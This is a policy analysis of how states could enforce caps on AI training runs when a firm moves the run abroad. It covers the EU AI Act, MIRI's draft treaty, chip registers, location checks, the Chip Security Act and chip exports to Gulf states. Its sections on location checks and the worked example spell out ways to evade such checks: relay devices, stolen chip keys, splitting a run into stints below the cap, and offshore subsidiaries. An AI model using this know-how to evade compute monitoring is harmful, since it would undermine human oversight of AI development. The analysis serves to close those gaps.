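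A developer that publishes open weights on a site Europeans can use has probably placed the model on the EU market. The AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose a systemic risk. In practice, the Commission can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

A developer can also publish a model's weights under a licence that excludes individuals and companies based in the EU. Meta did this in September 2024 with the versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images, although those excluded could still use other companies' products that contained the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market takes over the developer's duties, even though it may know very little about how the model was made.

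The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even without this exemption, rules on sales would not cover a foreign army that trained a model for its own use, because it would have nothing on the market. Such rules would not have covered the German flying school at Lipetsk for the same reason.

### Companies that leave or refuse to pay

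A company that stops selling in a market escapes most of its future duties there, though it can still owe fines for past breaches. For example, a 2023 Canadian law required large platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, presumably because news earned it little.

Leaving the EU would cost far more. Meta earned about 23 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, which includes some countries outside the EU. But a developer could withdraw a single model and keep the rest of its EU business. The offshore run would continue, and the developer could still sell the model in America and Asia.

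Some companies have little to lose in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sold police forces searches of them. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview replied that it had no customers or offices in the EU and that EU law didn't apply to it. The authorities appear to have collected little or none of the money, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines.

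The Dutch authority looked for other ways to enforce the law, warning that Dutch organisations could face fines for using Clearview and saying it was examining whether the company's directors were personally liable. Regulators could also enforce the AI Act against users, since it covers companies in the EU that use AI systems in their work. It is easier to act against a bank in Amsterdam than against the foreign supplier of its software. An authorised representative would be less useful for collecting a fine, because fines for breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models fall on the developer.

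### Delayed and withheld products

Companies have delayed several AI products in the EU, usually by a few months.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition, according to Apple |
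| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None clearly stated |

Companies that want lighter regulation have an interest in blaming the law for a late launch, and some products might have arrived late anyway. Apple's case is more informative because it released the same features on Macs in the EU in October 2024. The competition rules it objected to covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. This suggests that the rules influenced the timing, although Apple could also have been using the delay to pressure the EU.

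None of these delays was clearly due to the AI Act, and all happened before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. But they show that companies can treat the EU separately from other markets. Each product was already on sale elsewhere, so the delay affected when Europeans could use it but did not stop its development.

### Whether large markets export their rules

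Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the EU often regulates companies far beyond its borders without a treaty. She called this the "Brussels Effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. In her account, the effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, and customers who can't easily move away. Making one version for the EU and another for everyone else must also be impractical or too expensive for a company.

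Apple's responses to two EU rules show why the last condition matters. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on new iPhones worldwide, because separate hardware would have been expensive. When the EU required Apple to allow other companies' app stores on the iPhone, Apple initially allowed them only in the EU, since software can check where a user is.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in a 2022 report, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They thought at least some of the EU's rules were likely to affect products elsewhere. Training a large model is so expensive that a developer will usually want to sell the same model in every market. If the developer filters European publishers' work out of its training data, or tightens security around the weights, to comply with EU rules, customers in Brazil will get a model made the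 same way.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a more limited effect. In a 2022 article he argued that the AI Act would influence online platforms and products sold internationally, but would have much less effect on software that companies tailor to local uses such as hiring. In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu warn that other countries may copy the Act's product-safety approach, which could spread weaker protection for fundamental rights than the EU wants.

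Other governments can also use this method without copying every rule. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. If enough large markets did this, a developer would find it much harder to recover the cost of a training run that broke their rules.

The theory works less well for a limit on the size of training runs. Developers already sell models in several sizes, so if the EU banned models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer could offer Europeans a smaller model and sell its largest elsewhere. The ban would prevent the larger training run only if the developer needed European sales to pay for it.

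## Draft AI treaties, non-party states and moved chips

Rules on sales don't limit what a developer can train if it is willing to give up the market they cover. A treaty could cap the training run itself, but it would bind only the states that consented to it. No such treaty is in force. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power and negotiating the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. The cap would be global only once every state had joined.

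### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, believes that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. Its governance team has written a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, most with commentary. MIRI still presented that version in its *Summary* (2026) in May 2026, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings in July.

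The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would form its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed, while a technical body kept track of chips and training runs. The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
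| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping chips outside monitored sites | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Banned |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The 10^26 FLOP run in the opening example would be a hundred times the training cap of 10^24, and DeepSeek's V3 would have been about three times the cap. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated 8-bit speed, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the chip limit helps enforce the training cap. The American threshold of November 2026 for remote access is about 47 times higher than the chip limit.

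### What the draft requires when a firm goes abroad

Under Article IV, a party may not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the cap. If a firm in a party state rents chips in a state outside the agreement, its home state would probably have to forbid the rental, because the firm is clearly within the home state's jurisdiction and the article doesn't limit the ban to runs at home.

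It is less clear whether the draft applies if the firm sets up a subsidiary in the host country, because the draft has no clause on nationals, subsidiaries or ownership. A party could choose whether to read "jurisdiction" as including the subsidiary. An engineer who emigrates raises the same problem, which the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids by explicitly covering citizens abroad.

Article VIII of the MIRI draft is wider, but it covers only research. Parties may not assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising or supplying chips for it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states, if it is a party, must stop its own part of the work. But prohibited research mostly means work on better training methods and better chips, so a very large training run that used only well-known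 methods might not count. The coalition could still rely on Article I, which bans anything that materially advances towards ASI. It would be simpler for Article IV to repeat the assistance clause and also cover citizens and majority-owned subsidiaries.

The draft treaty would protect informants better than the Treaty of Versailles did. Parties would have to protect people who report violations and offer them asylum, so an engineer who exposed a secret training run could at least leave a country whose government approved of the run.

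### Chips already in a state outside the agreement

The host in this example has no obligations to the coalition, so the coalition would have to restrict its supplies. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-party states. Sales of other advanced chips would also need approval. A state that wants a modern computing industry would therefore have a strong reason to join.

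The export ban does not cover chips that arrived earlier. If Malaysia stayed out of the treaty, the roughly 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly arranged to use there could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about nine hours at 40 percent of their rated speed. The host country's advantage would fade because AI chips are useful for only a few years, but many banned runs could finish in that time.

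Non-parties could still rent chips inside the coalition, where inspectors would monitor how the chips are used. Scher and colleagues suggest banning these rentals too if necessary. A ban might backfire, because monitored rentals give outside states less reason to build their own data centers.

A party could also leave the treaty, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government that left to host banned training would have little reason to comply. The draft acknowledges that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

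### Jurisdictional certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 report by Robert Trager and co-authors, relies on trade restrictions. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not individual companies, if their regulation of AI met an agreed standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell chips to uncertified states, and the organization could make both bans a condition of certification. The proposal borrows from the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering.

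A firm that moved its training run to an uncertified state could finish it there but would struggle to sell the results. The certification standard would determine whether the firm had also broken the law at home. If the standard covered only work within a state's territory, the home state could keep its certificate while its firms trained abroad. To prevent this, the standard would need to cover work abroad by the state's nationals and its firms' subsidiaries.

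Customs officers would find the import ban hard to apply because they can't tell from looking at a car whether its designers used a model trained in an uncertified state. The model's developer could also copy the finished weights to a certified state and sell access from there, unless the ban applied to any model trained outside the certified states.

| | MIRI draft | Jurisdictional certification |
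|---|---|---|
| Duty of the firm's home state | Probably must forbid the run; unclear for a subsidiary | Depends on the certification standard |
| Duty of an outside host | None | None |
| New chips for the host | Presumption of denial | Certified states can refuse to supply them |
| Sale of the resulting model | No specific ban, though parties can impose trade sanctions | Certified states ban it |
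| Last resort | Sabotage or military action | Exclusion from trade |

Certification carries much less risk of war, and a small trading country could hardly ignore it. It would work less well against a state with a large home market. The organization might also hesitate to refuse certification to the United States or China, because the other members would then have to stop buying from one of their main suppliers.

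### Registers, inspections and sales records

Both proposals depend on knowing where the chips are. Under the MIRI draft, each party would have 120 days to list every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with locations and, where possible, serial numbers. Each party would have to update its list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that an owner could not report working chips as scrap and ship them out.

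A training run can finish before the register is next updated. If 5,000 H100s were secretly moved to a non-party state the day after an update, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days once running there at half their rated 8-bit speed. The next update might be nearly three months away. The draft therefore adds continuous monitoring at declared sites, which should reveal a missing rack much sooner.

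Sales records can show which chips never entered the register. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes most of the advanced processors in them, so investigators would have few suppliers to question. But sales records can't trace chips any further once a smuggler has bought them through a false customer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters much. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) quotes the company as calling the diversion found so far a drop in the ocean compared with the computing power China already has.

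Large clusters are also visible from outside. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, along with power lines and substations that satellites can photograph. The draft would have inspectors watching every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. Reaching the smallest covered clusters would take two years. These dates look optimistic, especially the first, but the order makes sense because the biggest clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

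The coalition could monitor a state outside the treaty through satellites, sales records and informants, but it couldn't send inspectors without that state's consent. It might find a large data center and still not know whether the chips inside were training a model or answering customers' questions.

### Location checks by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it an unpredictable message, the chip signs the message with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go there and back. The greatest possible distance is therefore:

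distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A cautious inspector would use 1,500 km, because a cheater might use a radio link, and radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fiber.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. The 1,000 km circle around it contains Singapore and much of Sumatra, so a 10-millisecond reply can't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. It shows that the chip isn't in mainland China or on Hainan, a Chinese island whose nearest point is about 1,900 km away. With several servers, the inspector can draw several circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap. But only a narrow strait separates Johor from Singapore, and no realistic network timing could establish which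 side a chip was on.

A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a host can add delay, so a long round trip doesn't show that a chip is outside a forbidden region. It doesn't show that the chip is inside one either. A chip that replies in 40 milliseconds could be 4,000 km away or in the next street on a congested network. To prove where a chip is, an honest owner therefore needs a nearby server and a good connection to it.

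A cheat could leave a small device in Kuala Lumpur that relays each message to a chip in Shenzhen. The cities are about 2,500 km apart, so the detour adds at least 25 milliseconds by fiber, and a server that accepted only replies within 19 milliseconds would reject them. The relay is more likely to work if reply times vary a lot among chips that haven't been moved, because the server must then allow more time. Each extra millisecond allows the chip to be another 100 km away.

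Stealing the key is a more serious attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI paper, calls this the main security problem, because another device could then impersonate the chip. If the device in Kuala Lumpur had a copy of the key, it could sign the messages while the real chip worked in Shenzhen.

Location checks can reveal that chips were smuggled or moved from a party state to a non-party state, but even a perfect check cannot show who is using them. It would not detect a rental like ByteDance's in Malaysia, where the chips apparently stayed in place.

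### What tests have shown

Location checks are cheap by the standards of arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a software-only system with several dozen servers. It adds that the H100 chip already has secure hardware that could sign its replies to the servers. A manufacturer could introduce the checks through a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Owners can refuse an update, so the MIRI draft would bundle it with security fixes they need.

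*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also reports measurements on real chips. Using 167 servers, the method placed a V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all eleven decoys. It placed a B200 within 44 km. The method recognises a chip by tiny differences in speed between its parts instead of by a secret key, and a relay device could not reproduce those differences. The results are encouraging, but the hosts cooperated. The tests show that an honest data center can prove roughly where it is, which is easier than finding chips that a government wants to hide.

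New hardware might make cheating harder. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that the reply bypasses the owner's software and network. By their figures, a checking station could be up to 1,410 km from the chip and still catch an attacker 3,000 km away, compared with 619 km for an earlier design. The station would also check which phone mast the chip reported using against the phone company's records, but in a state outside the treaty, that company would answer to the host government.

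Chips already installed would need a different solution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a separate security device that sits beside a chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing machines. Those machines would have to be located before the device could be fitted.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

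The United States may soon require location checks on chips without a treaty. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

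The Senate then added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to keep it in the final version. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. The bill was therefore likely to become law, but had not yet done so.

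An August 2025 version of the Chip Security Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to require location checks on advanced chips before their export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. It left the method fairly open. The July *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) listed signal-delay checks, on-site audits and, in some cases, certificates from American companies. A data center could presumably pass an audit and ship its chips out the following week. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

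The Act would locate chips but not disable them. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause the group quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring one, so a chipmaker could still add one. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. The MIRI draft mentions a similar option, in which chips need regular approval from several countries, and *5G CATS* includes permissions that soon expire. Such a lock could disable a chip after it had moved to an uncooperative state, which no location check can do. It would also let the licensing governments shut down other countries' data centers, so many buyers would probably look for chips without it.

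In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location-check requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. Infobae reported that Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account easier to believe. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, and said the software could show which country the chips were in. At the end of November 2026 it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use the software so the Commerce Department could audit their chips. The program already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is only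 about three times the number in ByteDance's Malaysian arrangement. Still, Nvidia can require the software by contract, which gives it a form of access to foreign data centers that the US government lacks.

### Why a state might stay outside

A state outside the treaty could charge a high price for hosting banned work. A stricter treaty would make that work more valuable, and under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, nearly all frontier training would have to move outside the treaty to continue. Malaysia's rentals to Chinese companies were a milder version of the same business.

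Supporters of the MIRI draft can reply that the host would lose its supply of new chips and might face sanctions. This is a good answer for a country that depends on American and Chinese trade, but it is less convincing for a government already under heavy sanctions, or one that believes it could build ASI before its chips wore out. MIRI expects most governments to join once they understand the danger. If a government never accepts that the danger is real, the coalition has to rely on pressure.

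### Force against a state outside the agreement

The MIRI draft would authorise that pressure openly. Article XII starts with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build ASI, a party may then sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force, as a last resort. The acting state must explain itself publicly and stop once the threat ends.

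Much of this would probably be unlawful. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The draft invokes self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run isn't an attack, and experts disagree about whether it would lead to a catastrophe. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had also justified as self-defence. The draft cites more recent strikes on Iran and Iraq as precedents, but the fact that governments use force in this way doesn't make it legal.

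Parties to the draft treaty would agree not to treat such an action as aggression, but a non-party host would have made no such promise. Article 103 of the UN Charter also puts members' obligations under the Charter above those under any other treaty. The Security Council could solve the legal problem by authorising force or by binding every state to a cap, as it did with the requirements of Resolution 1540. But Britain, France or Russia could veto either step even if the United States and China agreed.

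The danger of a strike is at least as serious as the legal problem. A strike could kill people working at the data center and start a war, possibly with a nuclear power. It might also come too late, since someone could already have copied the model's weights to another country. The Executive Council would review each action, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

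Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance and compares it to earlier alliances between former enemies that faced a common threat. He and his co-authors argue that a clear threat of force makes its use less likely. That could well be true for a small country with one large data center, but the threat seems much less likely to work on a nuclear-armed state, which could threaten to retaliate.

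### New chip factories and better algorithms

Denying chips to outside states works only while the coalition controls chip production, which looks feasible at present. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan can't easily join a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues note that it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could take a similar approach to an AI treaty.

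China is developing its own chip industry, so the plan would probably fail without China's participation. If China joined, any country outside the coalition would need many years to build a supply chain from nothing. The draft would also limit chip production and stop parties from researching better chips. A rival outside the coalition could continue that research, but it would start far behind without the coalition's equipment.

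Better algorithms are a more difficult problem. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If this continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10^25, and sixteen chips would do the work of 432. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from sixteen H100s to less than one. A firm moving abroad might then need only a small office with a few machines instead of a large data center.

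The draft would restrict research for this reason. It would also let the head of the technical body lower the caps immediately for thirty days, and for longer with the Executive Council's approval. But neither measure would bind an outside state, and if its universities kept publishing better methods, developers everywhere could read them. The coalition would at least have a manageable number of people to watch, since the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview these researchers and monitor where they work. But the draft doesn't clearly require a researcher's home government to make it illegal to take a job in an outside state.

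## One relocated training run tested against each hook

Suppose a group of states caps training runs by treaty at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. A firm in one of these states wants to train a much larger model. It sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in a state outside the treaty, and the subsidiary rents 20,000 B200s from a local data center company for 90 days. Most of the engineers write the code in the firm's home state, and a few travel to the host country to start the run. The firm plans to sell the model wherever it can.

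At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips would perform:

20,000 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The total is 14 times the cap, and the run would pass the cap on its seventh day. The 40 percent is an assumption, but to stay under the cap for 90 days, the firm would have to use less than 3 percent of the chips' rated speed for training. The rental invoice would therefore be strong evidence even without the data center's usage logs. The firm could still claim that the chips were serving customers, or that it had trained many small models, so investigators would want its internal messages too.

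### Work done at home

The home state can regulate work done on its soil, which here includes writing the code and preparing the data, and police could search the firm's offices for evidence. But if the law bans only "training" within the country, the firm can argue that the training took place on rented chips abroad. That argument would probably succeed, since Getty had to drop a similar claim against Stability. A territorial cap would also need to cover the preparatory work, and the firm could still avoid it by moving its engineers abroad.

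A law that covers nationals would still apply to those engineers abroad, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to have such a law for chemical weapons. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular engineer worked on the run and knew it would exceed the cap. Knowledge should be fairly easy to prove, because engineers plan the size of a large run before they start it. Most of the American staff who left Chinese chip plants in October 2022 did so within days and without any prosecution, so a law like this may work mainly by deterrence. However, the subsidiary can avoid the law by hiring engineers of other nationalities.

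### The parent company

After *Sensor*, the home state takes less legal risk by regulating the parent instead of the subsidiary. It could forbid the parent to fund, staff or supply the run, or it could copy the "all reasonable steps" duty in the American outbound investment rule.

Much of the evidence would be at the parent's headquarters. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $170 million, and a new subsidiary with no income would need outside money to pay for it. If bank records showed that the money came from the parent, the home state could fine the parent or order it to cut off the subsidiary's access to the parent's code, as Dresser's American offices did to their French engineers in 1982. The run would continue if the subsidiary already had a full copy of the code.

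This looks like the most useful hook when a firm keeps its headquarters at home, because the home state can use it without anyone else's consent.

### The chips and the country that hosts them

The chips' origin gives the United States a hook, but the United States may not be the firm's home state. Section 744.24 applies only to customers from the restricted countries. If the firm is headquartered in Shanghai, its 20,000 B200s amount to 720 million TPP, 60 times the threshold, and supplying them for this purpose requires a licence. If the firm is headquartered in London, the rule doesn't apply, and a British cap would depend on American officials writing a new rule or pressuring the data center.

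Pressure from US officials may be enough if the data center's operator is American. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Tencent had reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years. Oracle called off the deal at the start of November 2026 after US officials raised concerns, though the remote-access rule was not yet out. American operators are hard to avoid. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centers, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

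The firm in this example has rented from a local company instead. The United States could cut off only that company's future chips, as it did with Megaspeed, and would first have to identify the customer. ChinaTalk doubts that BIS will enforce the new rule consistently. In its model, for every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, the computing power available for China's most advanced training falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028.

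The host state has the most direct power over the run because the chips are on its territory. Its officials could read the usage logs and order the operator to stop the job the same day. But the host never joined the treaty and benefits from the rental. Malaysia left such decisions to its data centers in June 2025, but Zaire and Argentina ended their rocket projects when they needed something from the governments that objected.

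Location checks wouldn't help much here, since they can't show whose model is running on the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes the same limitation in its count of large clusters by country, because customers can use many of them remotely.

Even if the host did stop the job, the firm might not lose much. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so they can resume after a fault. If the host intervened on day 60, the firm would have a model trained with 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which it could copy to another country and finish in a month. It could also plan the run from the start as fifteen six-day stints in different places, each just under the cap. A cap therefore needs to count all the computing power used to train a model, wherever the developer used it.

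### Selling the model

The home state can also ban the sale of any model whose training exceeded the cap. If it defines sale as the EU's AI Act does, the ban would cover online access to a model that stays on a foreign server. The regulator would need to know how much computing power was used to train the model. It could require the developer to declare this, and a false declaration might be easier to prosecute than the training itself.

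The ban would prevent the run only if the firm needed revenue from that market to pay for it. A country of ten million people could keep the model off its own market but probably couldn't stop anyone from training it.

| Hook | Could a rule cover the run? | Who could enforce it | Evidence needed | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Only the work done at home | Home police and courts | Code records and messages from the firm's offices | Getty |
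| Nationality of staff | Yes, for the home state's citizens | Home courts, once they can arrest the staff | Who worked on the run and what they knew | Chip engineers, 2022 |
| Ownership of the subsidiary | Yes, through duties on the parent | Home regulators | Bank transfers, contracts, board papers | *Sensor*; the outbound investment rule |
| Origin of the chips | Yes, but today only for firms from restricted countries | The United States, through suppliers and operators | Sales records and customer checks | The November 2026 rule |
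| Location of the chips | Yes, if the host chooses to make one | The host | Usage logs | Malaysia, 2025 |
| Sale of the model | Yes, in each market that adopts one | That market's regulator | Total computing power used | The EU's AI Act |

### If the founders leave

Now suppose the founders close the parent company, incorporate in the host state and move there. The home state no longer has a parent company to regulate. The founders are still its citizens, so a law on nationals would cover them until they changed nationality. But the host probably wouldn't extradite them for something it allows, so they could stay out of reach there, as Frans van Anraat did in Iraq for about fourteen years.

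Manus's founders remained within Beijing's reach after the company moved to Singapore, which shows how hard it is to leave completely. To get out of reach, the founders in this section's example and any colleagues they couldn't replace would have to take everything with them and stay away.

The move could also weaken the American hook. A Shanghai firm that truly transferred its headquarters and ultimate parent to Singapore might fall outside section 744.24, although the customer checks would still cover Chinese owners. A ban on sales would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on where the developer is based.

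### If the chips are Chinese

If the data center used Huawei's Ascend chips, the United States would keep a legal argument but lose most of its practical control. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked violating American export law, because they had probably been made with American technology and without the necessary licence. A data center that buys nothing from American companies could ignore the warning. China could impose its own conditions on exports of the chips, but the case of the Garpiya drone suggests that it may not do so when the customer is a partner.

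The larger obstacle for the firm is supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. It estimates Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's would be less than 4 percent of that. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also estimates 4 percent for 2026, though it assumes Huawei will make two million chips.

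The 20,000 B200s in this example equal about 45,000 H100s, or roughly 5 percent of Huawei's output for the year. The real share would be higher, because half of Huawei's chips have slow memory and are designed for the first stage of answering a query. The version with faster memory, the 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the firm would need about 90,000 of them, more than a quarter of those Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese developers want those chips too, so a foreign firm would probably need Beijing's help to get them.

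Supply may not improve soon. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Smuggled American chips are a more plausible source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is somewhat higher than other estimates, but even the low end of its range is six times what this run needs. An outside state that could attract a small part of that trade wouldn't need Huawei's chips.

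### If the firm keeps the model to itself

A ban on sales does nothing if the firm never sells the model, just as a sales ban would not have stopped the flying school at Lipetsk. Evidence is also harder to find, because no outsider can test the model and the firm has no product to explain.

The other hooks are unaffected, since they depend on the training and not on what happens to the model afterwards. The home state could also ban the use of an over-cap model on its territory. If analysts at the firm's head office queried the model every day, that use would take place at home, where police could find records of it. To avoid the ban, the firm would have to keep both the model and its users abroad.

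### If the host government is a partner

A host government that owns part of the data center, or wants the model, is unlikely to stop the run, hand over the usage logs or extradite the engineers. The German flying school at Lipetsk stayed open for almost seven years after the press exposed Germany's military dealings with Russia, and it closed only after relations between the two governments had weakened.

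The best current example of such a partnership is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), although nobody has accused it of hosting banned work. G42, an Emirati AI company, is leading construction of a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A firm that trained a model with G42 would be close to the state even if no ministry signed the contract.

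But the UAE relies on American chips and accepted conditions to get them. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers, The Straits Times reports. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* describes the investment as a commitment to match what the UAE spends at home. The US government approved the first exports in November 2025, allowing G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Approval also depended on security guarantees, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), and the UAE's ambassador announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026.

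In July 2026 BIS went further and moved the UAE into a more favourable group of countries, as its notice in the Federal Register explains. Suppliers still need a licence to send advanced chips there, except to the buyers that Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI
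- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, for 270 days
- other Emirati companies that BIS approves one by one.

The November rule seems to have kept this arrangement, since Holland & Knight describes an exception for preapproved buyers. G42's approval expires around April 2027, after which it must either become a "U.S. company" or apply to stay on the list.

These terms give the United States considerable influence over a training run on the campus. Only 200 megawatts of the planned 5 gigawatts were due to open in 2026, so most of the chips have yet to arrive, and G42 would be risking those deliveries for one customer. That influence will shrink as the chips arrive. The exemption for government agencies may also be a weak point, because a ministry could receive chips without a licence and then take part in the run itself.

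Saudi Arabia has announced three campuses totalling 3.5 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, and suppliers still need a licence to send advanced chips there. Humain, a state-owned Saudi company, received approval for the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025. Either company's allowance would be enough for this run.

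| Fact changed | What the treaty's members lose | What they can still use | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders re-incorporate and emigrate | The parent company, and most chances of an arrest | Sales bans, and chip controls if they cover the new company | Van Anraat; Manus as a partial exception |
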